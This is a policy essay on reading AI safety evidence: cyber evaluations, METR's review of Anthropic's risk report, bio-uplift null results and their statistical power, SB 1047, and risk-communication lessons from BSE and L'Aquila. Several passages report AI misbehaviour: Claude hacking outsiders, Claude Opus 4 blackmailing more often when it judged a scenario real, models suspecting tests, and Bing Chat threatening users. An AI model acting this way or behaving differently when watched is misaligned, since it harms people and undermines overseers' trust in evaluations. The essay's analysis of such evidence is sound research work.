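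The results went out of date within about a month. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). This contradicted any reading of the April failure as a sign that industrial sites were out of reach.

The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If the attempts were independent, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%, so two equally capable models could easily produce those results. The completion of Cooling Tower is more informative because no model had managed it before.

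The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported the retest. The "all" in its headline was accurate, but UK AISI had only two cyberattack simulations. The article also describes how the institute kept revising its estimate of the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

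### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR responded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

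A company can argue that its model couldn't cause a catastrophe, that it wouldn't try, or that someone would stop it. Anthropic made all three arguments in its eight claims, which include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across many situations without anyone knowing, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. METR agreed mostly because of the models' limits, so its agreement could soon be out of date. A more capable model would weaken METR's main reason for agreeing, even if the model were just as well aligned and Anthropic monitored it just as closely.

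METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the company would have written much the same report about a riskier model, the report is weak evidence that these models are safe. The reviewers had read the internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public report, however carefully, would have been too reassured about the monitoring.

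A press officer could truthfully shorten all this to "independent reviewers agree that the risk is low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, kept both parts of the verdict by writing in a heading that METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that risk is low. However, "affirms" is firmer than a best guess, and "questions" is milder than "far from adequate".

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, criticized the company over the letter, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic later retreated from this claim, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The break-ins alone were not enough to determine whether Claude had misaligned goals.

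The terms of a review affect how much it can show. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced different terms for later work. Six METR staff would get almost the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

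Reviewers got better access without the public seeing more. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information, and it removed a lot from METR's November assessment of AI research at the company. METR was free to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to conclude from it. An official comparing outside reviews should therefore check what the reviewers saw, what the lab removed, and whether the lab had a veto.

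### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in such tests harder to interpret, though the figure on its own doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested or behaved any differently.

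Suppose the model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. If in 96% of those runs the model considered that it might be in a test, a cautious official might count only the other 40. The upper bound would then be 7.5%, 25 times as high. Even this bound could be too low, since a model might suspect a test without revealing it.

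Ignoring the other 960 runs could also be too strict. If the model suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, its good behaviour may carry over. Testers would need to know how often this happens and whether the model behaves worse when it doesn't. In the earlier blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when it concluded that the situation was real, which suggests that the difference can be large.

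In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already considered how test awareness might weaken a clean alignment result. Anthropic then sent METR a revised report, which METR also reviewed, so anyone who cites METR's opinion has to specify which version it was about.

Observing models in real use could reveal some of what tests miss, but it is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

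### Whether evaluations make inaction seem normal

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Anton Leicht argues that evaluations are easy to misread. Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that people can see as either animal. When a model does something alarming under particular conditions, people who were already worried focus on what it did, while those who were not worried focus on the conditions.

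Leicht thinks both groups are often wrong. A model that becomes more capable in general will become better at some dangerous tasks, which may not be a concern if the model is unlikely to use those abilities or if nobody can easily access them. But a result shouldn't be dismissed just because testers prompted the model to misbehave, since ordinary users can write bad prompts too. As long as the two sides interpret results so differently, they are unlikely to agree on a threshold beyond which a lab should not release a model.

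Publicity makes this worse. Leicht suggests that the media can distinguish at best between "could", "can" and "will", so a behaviour that appears in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one that appears in half of them. Labs can benefit from such headlines because a frightening model also seems impressive. Critics can then dismiss evaluations as lab marketing. They can also point out that some funders support both the groups that run evaluations and those that lobby governments to require them.

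Leicht's other main worry is that labs publish alarming results and then release the model anyway. When the essay appeared, no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve particular results before release. Each time a worrying result has no consequences, officials get more used to not reacting. Opponents of regulation can later say that evaluators worried about o1 too, that OpenAI released it anyway, and that no harm followed.

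Leicht argues that evaluators face a dilemma. If their results show serious danger now, they should be calling for labs to stop. If the results only indicate where the technology is heading, evaluators who announce them dramatically will lose credibility they will need later. This is a little too simple, because a result can justify a response between a halt and an unrestricted release. Anthropic chose such a response when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

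In June 2026, the US government forced Fable 5 offline after hearing about a test result, which also suggests that officials have not learned to ignore such results. But the government had no agreed threshold, and the two sides interpreted the same bypass in opposite ways, much as Leicht describes.

Leicht proposes attaching a clear recommendation to each evaluation, ranging from no release to unrestricted release, and stating whether the result matters for the current model or for future ones. Outsiders could later check whether anyone had really raised a false alarm. Someone other than the testers could make the recommendation, which would suit UK AISI because it depends on the labs' goodwill and might lose access to the next model if it publicly opposed a release.

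Leicht does not want governments to give up on evaluations. Without them, rules would have to rely on cruder signs of danger, such as the computing power used in training, and would restrict some harmless models while missing some dangerous ones. UK AISI's report on Mythos gave the British government its own check on Anthropic's claims. It also advised organizations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs, which was good advice whether or not Mythos could successfully attack a well-defended network.

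## When missing evidence of harm is read as evidence of safety

UK AISI's tests of Mythos found dangerous abilities. Other tests find none, which researchers call a null result, and officials then have to work out whether the model lacks such abilities or the test missed them. In an uplift study, a null result means that people who had the model did no better than people who didn't, or so little better that chance could explain the gap. The best-known null results in AI safety concern biological weapons, and they are easy to mistake for proof that AI is harmless.

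### What makes a null result informative

A null result is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected the harm. Similarly, a red team's failure to break a model means little unless the team usually breaks unsafe ones. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real effect. Suppose a trial has 90% power to detect a model that doubles a novice's odds of success, and the usual 5% risk of a false positive. A null result is then about 9.5 times as likely if the model gives no help as it is if the model doubles those odds.

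A study is more likely to detect a real effect when it has more participants, and less likely when very few of them succeed. If three people in a hundred succeed without a model, doubling that rate adds only three more successes per hundred, a difference that chance can easily hide.

Even a large trial will miss a harm that its tasks don't involve. Written answers can't show whether someone could do the laboratory work, and a test that lasts an afternoon doesn't measure what a person could learn in two months. The results also apply only to the models tested, and careful trials take so long that developers have often released better models by the time the results come out.

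### The 2024 studies by OpenAI and RAND

When Dario Amodei warned the Senate about AI and biological weapons in 2023, Anthropic had not published a comparison of what people could do with AI and what they could do with the internet alone. Two studies made that comparison in January 2024.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. OpenAI gave the biologists in the GPT-4 group a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. Rocco Casagrande, a co-author, had brought the test tubes to the White House the year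 before, but that demonstration had no comparison group.

With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for making many comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups give 50 possible comparisons. Under the usual correction for that many, a difference is significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than once in 1,000 trials, instead of once in 20. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

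Correcting for multiple comparisons makes sense for a drug company that might otherwise search 50 outcomes for one success. In a safety test, however, a missed danger can do much more harm than a false alarm, as OpenAI pointed out. OpenAI also wrote that a study the size of its own could detect only very large effects. Its summary that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" therefore sounds more certain than the data justified, although the next sentence called the finding inconclusive.

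*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the American policy research institute RAND, compared attack plans written with and without a chatbot. Fifteen small teams played attackers, such as a doomsday cult, and each had seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Judges rated each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and for its logistics, then combined the ratings so that strength in one could not make up for failure in the other. For example, a plan rated 9 for one and 1 for the other would score 3.

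In RAND's study, plans for a biological attack were not statistically significantly more viable when teams used a chatbot, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities. But with only four teams in the comparison group, the study could have missed a substantial effect. One team that knew chatbots well but lacked biological or operational experience scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND interpreted this as a sign that a team's members mattered more than the chatbot. It could also mean that skilled users got more out of the models, and one team's result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

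The studies' conclusions grew broader as people repeated them. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes RAND as concluding that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by anyone other than a state. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement because the teams had only written plans. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter item for policy readers, also presented the lack of a significant difference as a fact about what the models could do. A forum post announced OpenAI's study under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, though OpenAI had reported a small improvement.

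RAND's researchers had been more careful about future models. They wrote that they hadn't measured how far the models they tested were from being useful to an attacker, and DailyAI quoted Mouton as warning that later models might close the gap. Both studies had tested models from mid-2023.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test by the research non-profit Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions learning techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a relatively safe virus in a fully equipped laboratory and received goals but no instructions. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic,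 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut people's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

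The AI group did better on most of the other measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they added later, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little and is unlikely to have helped enormously.

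The trial had less power than its designers intended because fewer people finished the core tasks than the 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group they had assumed. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The null result was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds. An official who initially thought those two possibilities equally likely should be about 60% confident after the trial that AI made no difference. The trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, so the same calculation comparing no effect with a tripling gives 78% confidence in no effect.

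Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* appeared on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the study's first session, and describes its result as a snapshot of mid-2025. The result was a year old by June 2026, when officials and Anthropic were arguing about Fable 5.

Forecasters responded proportionately to the result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts and virologists, to predict it. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

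### No help, or proof of danger

This trial is too limited to show that AI gives no help with bioweapons. The participants were novices, so the result is little guide to what AI could do for a trained biologist. Many made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Even if AI adds little, that wouldn't mean novices are harmless. Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, and more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But none of them had to obtain materials or combine the steps into a complete project.

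The opposite mistake is to treat high scores on biology benchmarks as proof that novices can now build weapons. Participants in the trial could use OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts had expected benchmark performance to matter a great deal. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on such a test.

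A study of computer-based tasks from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large benefit. It gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone. Both studies used models of about the same age, so the difference in results probably comes largely from the tasks. AI was very good at answering biology questions but much less useful to beginners at a laboratory bench.

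| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI | Models from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written questions, up to 5 hours | Slightly higher scores, not significant | Mid-2023 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Attack plans, over 7 weeks | No significant difference | Mid-2023 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work, over 8 weeks | No significant difference in finishing the core tasks | Mid-2025 |
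| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based problems, up to 13 hours | About four times as accurate | Mid-2025 |

Less than two years after its null result, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing, and may create a false sense of security. The paper draws on cases such as a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make explosives. His success suggests that a determined amateur can learn difficult techniques, but it doesn't show how much a chatbot would help. Because RAND has published both conclusions, an official who cites it for either one should give the date and the type of evidence.

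In five lessons published by METR, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial warns policymakers against relying on trials or benchmarks alone. Benchmarks could help rule out danger when models scored below experts, but most no longer can. Trials are more realistic but may understate the risk if participants are slow to learn how to use the models.

Trials are also too slow for commercial releases. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The author proposes running benchmark tests on every model and a large trial about every six months to check what the scores mean in practice. Staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Studies of whether AI helps teams of experts will be harder still, and the author wants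 researchers to start piloting them now. The last lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

### The SB 1047 dispute

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Much of the 2024 debate was about whether anyone had shown that such a risk existed.

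Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed the bill in an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties or created weapons. Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

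The members of Congress were right that nobody had documented a mass-casualty attack made possible by an advanced model. But the bill was mainly about models that didn't exist yet, and the fact that earlier models were harmless is weak evidence that much more capable ones will be. The uplift studies available at the time couldn't show whether future models would be safe, because they were small and tested models from 2023. Newsom's position was different, since a governor can accept that a danger is plausible and still want better evidence that a particular law would reduce it.

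Neither the members nor the governor cites a test in the passages quoted by Casper and colleagues, who also quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre. In a discussion of the Trump administration's priorities, Helberg dismissed rules on AI discrimination because there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of a problem. The amount of evidence depends partly on what researchers look for. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but studies still find subtler biases in how models describe such groups.

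In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 and announced that the government had analysed and approved it. Without details of how CAISI tested the safeguards, outsiders can't estimate how likely the testing was to detect a weakness if one existed.

### Tobacco, climate and the demand for proof

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof can keep a government ignorant. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. If officials require evidence of harm before they make companies report anything, they may never get it.

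A lack of past harm is especially misleading for unprecedented disasters, because the record looks clean until the first one happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successful flights are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four.

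The paper compares calls for more evidence about AI with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. It sets an excerpt from the Lofgren letter, with the subject blacked out, beside 1965 congressional testimony on smoking and a 1990 argument against climate action, for readers to guess which is which. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped delay action on smoking, later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

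Calls to wait for more evidence about AI resemble the tobacco industry's arguments, which is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. Casper and colleagues report that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had business ties that the article didn't disclose. But similar wording doesn't make the argument wrong, and the comparison uses cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. By 1965, researchers had extensive data on the deaths of smokers. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI, so a sceptic may be describing the evidence accurately.

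Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as requirements to register models or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing limits, but see it as a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the article they criticize, reserves its high standard of proof for "highly committal" policies, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule, and a lack of proven harm was a much better objection to its release ban than to its requirement for safety plans.

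*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of researchers' shared priorities, also calls on policymakers to set up reporting systems that generate evidence. Reporting takes work, however. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI, but that claim is easier to defend for large labs than for small ones.

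### When to act on weak evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. They warn policymakers against making strong commitments based on such speculation.

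In forecasts of Active Site's trial, the median virologist predicted that 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, nearly eight times the actual rate. If specialists can be that wrong about an eight-week experiment in their own field, governments should be cautious about their estimates of pandemic risk. But experts can also underestimate AI. Parry and colleagues note that its benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Poor forecasting makes the risk uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

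An uncertain risk can still be worth reducing. If the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, the expected toll would rise by 1,200 deaths a year. A precaution with few drawbacks could be worthwhile even if that estimate were several times too high, but one with serious drawbacks, such as withholding a model that helps medical researchers, would need much better evidence.

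Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma in their report, which Kapoor and Casper both helped write and which makes no policy recommendations. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Legislation often takes years, and the best models improve noticeably from month to month, so a model can be obsolete by the time the next study of it is finished.

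How much evidence officials need depends partly on whether they can reverse the decision. The METR author's proposal for a trial every six months assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if the next trial finds a problem. Anthropic can do that with a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A null result that justifies keeping a hosted model on sale for another six months may therefore be far too weak to justify publishing its weights.

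## What research on risk communication says about early reassurance

An inconclusive test does more harm once an official has told the public there is nothing to worry about. The best evidence on premature reassurance comes from older risks, such as infected food, earthquakes and vaccines.

Early reassurance can mislead people even when nobody lies. It usually begins when officials receive evidence that is uncertain but mostly encouraging. They fear that people will panic or overreact if they admit the uncertainty, so they leave it out and say that the product or place is safe. People who believe them stop taking precautions, and the agencies responsible for keeping the risk low may relax too. If the danger turns out to be real, it does more damage than it would have otherwise, and people are less likely to believe the next official statement, even if it is correct.

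### British beef and BSE

Vets first identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease, in British cattle in 1986. In February 1989 a government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this conclusion was wrong.

The public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the government had for years cited Southwood's conclusion, a provisional opinion, as if it were a scientific certainty. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger on camera.

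In November 1989 the government banned the brain, spinal cord and some other cattle organs from human food as a precaution, so the safety of beef depended on how well slaughterhouses removed them. But the inquiry found that the government had not told the public, or the people who had to carry out and enforce its precautions, about the possible risk to humans. Slaughterhouse workers who kept hearing that beef was safe had little reason to be thorough. In 1995, government inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses.

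The Meat and Livestock Commission, the beef industry's marketing body, also exaggerated. Driver (2000), in *BSE*, reports that the inquiry criticized the commission's former director-general, Colin Maclean, for a 1995 advertising campaign in which hyperbole replaced accuracy. The inquiry also criticized inaccurate statements from 1990 that suggested the precautions had been unnecessary. These statements were arguably worse than the adverts because they undermined the measures that made beef safer to eat.

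On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. Many of them may have eaten infected meat before ministers said anything about BSE, so the reassurance can't account for all the deaths.

The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. It called the campaign of reassurance a mistake that had left people feeling betrayed in 1996. Phillips recommended that governments admit uncertainty and trust the public to respond rationally. Thousands of documents supported the inquiry's account of what officials did, but it had no way to test its judgement about how the public would respond to openness.

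### The L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila increasingly often. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018), a legal study of the case, counts about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, who measured radon gas in the area, added to the alarm by predicting a strong earthquake. After a magnitude 4.1 shock on 30 March, the regional civil protection agency announced that it expected no more shocks, although nobody can predict earthquakes that well.

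Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, called a meeting in L'Aquila for the next day with members of the Major Risks Commission, the state's senior scientific advisers on disasters. The department announced that the purpose was to give residents all the available information. But in a wiretapped phone call quoted by the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, Bertolaso told a regional official that the meeting would silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries, and described it as a media operation.

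Shortly before the experts met, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the department's technical and operational section, told a local news outlet in an interview that the tremors were normal for the area, that there was no danger, and that there was no reason to expect stronger ones. The experts then concluded that a major earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule one out, according to the earth-science magazine Eos. De Bernardinis did not correct the interview at the press conference afterwards, and local and national media repeated it.

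Families in L'Aquila traditionally left the house after a strong shock in case a stronger one followed. Late on 5 April and shortly after midnight, two shocks of about magnitude 4 hit the city. They were no stronger than the one on 30 March, so they seemed to confirm that the tremors were not getting worse. Prosecutors argued that some residents stayed indoors because of the interview. At 3:32 am a magnitude 6.3 earthquake destroyed much of the city and killed 309 people.

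If the prosecutors were right, the interview made people less worried and also changed how they interpreted new evidence. A shock that would once have sent them outside would now have seemed like a reason to stay in bed.

In October 2012 a local court convicted De Bernardinis and six other experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. According to Physics World, the judge blamed their "conscious and uncritical" participation in Bertolaso's media operation. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the other six and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The case covered 29 of the deaths, and the court upheld his conviction for 13 of them, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

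Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, made these results final on 20 November 2015. It confirmed the acquittal of the six, according to an announcement by INGV, the national geophysics institute, whose former president was one of them. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reported. In 2016 a court also acquitted Bertolaso and found nothing criminal in the phone call, according to the news agency AGI (2016).

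The only conviction that survived in the case was for the reassuring interview. Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, point out that both higher courts considered the commission's work substantially correct, including its view that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake. The final judgments therefore don't support the common account that Italy punished scientists for failing to predict it.

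The courts struggled to establish whether the interview had caused anyone's death. The trial court relied on a cultural anthropologist's theory of how official information shapes group behaviour. The appeal court refused to treat this theory as a scientific law, because nobody had properly validated it or established its error rate. It started instead from the common experience that people tend to follow official advice backed by science. It then examined whether each victim had usually gone outside after a shock, had heard De Bernardinis's words and had changed their behaviour because of them. The courts rejected the defence's argument that the victims' free choice broke the causal link.

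This victim-by-victim approach probably explains why the court reached different verdicts on different deaths. It also produced unusually direct evidence that an official's reassurance can make people give up a precaution. But that evidence came largely from relatives and friends, whose memories the disaster may have influenced, and it doesn't show how many people in the city stayed indoors for the same reason. Crispi also reports that some legal scholars doubt whether criminal courts can reliably establish this kind of psychological cause.

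De Bernardinis could have calmed people without putting them at risk by saying that a major earthquake was unlikely but that they should still go outside after a strong shock. Residents lost a few hours' sleep by going outside, so it made sense even if the danger was small.

### How people respond to stated uncertainty

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they expect that disclosing it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

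In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a note that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the average ratings, which hardly depended on the topic.

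| What people rated | Figure alone | Figure with a range | Figure with a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure was | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the figure as less certain but did not significantly reduce their trust in the figure or in the writers. The sentence reduced trust in both. Combining the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that ranges slightly reduced trust in the figures, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

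These results suggest that officials can give a range with little downside, but that a vague warning may be worse than a precise one. Adding only the word "estimated" had no such downside, but it also didn't make people see the figure as uncertain. An official who calls a model's failure rate "an estimated 1%" therefore probably tells the audience little about how far off the figure could be.

In the second experiment, participants rated the figure as about equally uncertain even when the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range. The Brazilian mayors made a similar mistake when they gave too little extra weight to larger studies. A minister could get much the same impression from a range of 0% to 1% as from a range of 0% to 10%, unless someone explains what each would mean in practice.

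Immigration was a harder test because people already disagree about it. In the fourth experiment, participants with negative views of immigration trusted the migration figures less to begin with, but their views did not change how they responded to the uncertainty.

In the BBC experiment, researchers changed one sentence in a real news story that said unemployment had "unexpectedly" risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some readers also saw that the true rate was between 3.7% and 4.1%. They rated the figure as slightly more uncertain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The range included the old rate of 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen at all, which readers who saw only the headline figure couldn't have known.

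Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in a later experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, they report that giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

These experiments all asked people to rate a statistic. Participants did not have to decide whether to eat beef or sleep indoors, and nobody told them later that the figure had been wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether admitting uncertainty protects officials from losing trust when they have to reverse themselves.

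### When candour has a cost

Openness about bad news can make people less willing to do what officials want. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen et al., 2021) compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with open ones in experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. When the open message contained unfavourable facts, people were less willing to be vaccinated but trusted the health authorities more. The vague message did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

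Whether candour helps an official therefore depends partly on the official's goal. A health minister who needs people to accept a vaccine this month may lose something by being open, but one who expects to need the public's trust again next year has more to gain. Based on interviews in Germany, *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust* reports that people need honest information about scientific results to trust the process, but also react sensitively to unsettling messages about side effects.

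*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% felt that key information was missing. These self-reports are weaker evidence than an experiment, because people can't always tell what changed their minds, and those who already distrusted vaccines had a reason to blame the authorities.

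Kreps and Kriner (2020) came closest to testing a reversal, in five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasizing uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts, and downplaying it could increase support in the short term. But when a projection later proved wrong, that gain could shrink or become a loss. The short-term gain helps explain why officials keep using reassurance.

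### "No evidence" and the advice against over-reassurance

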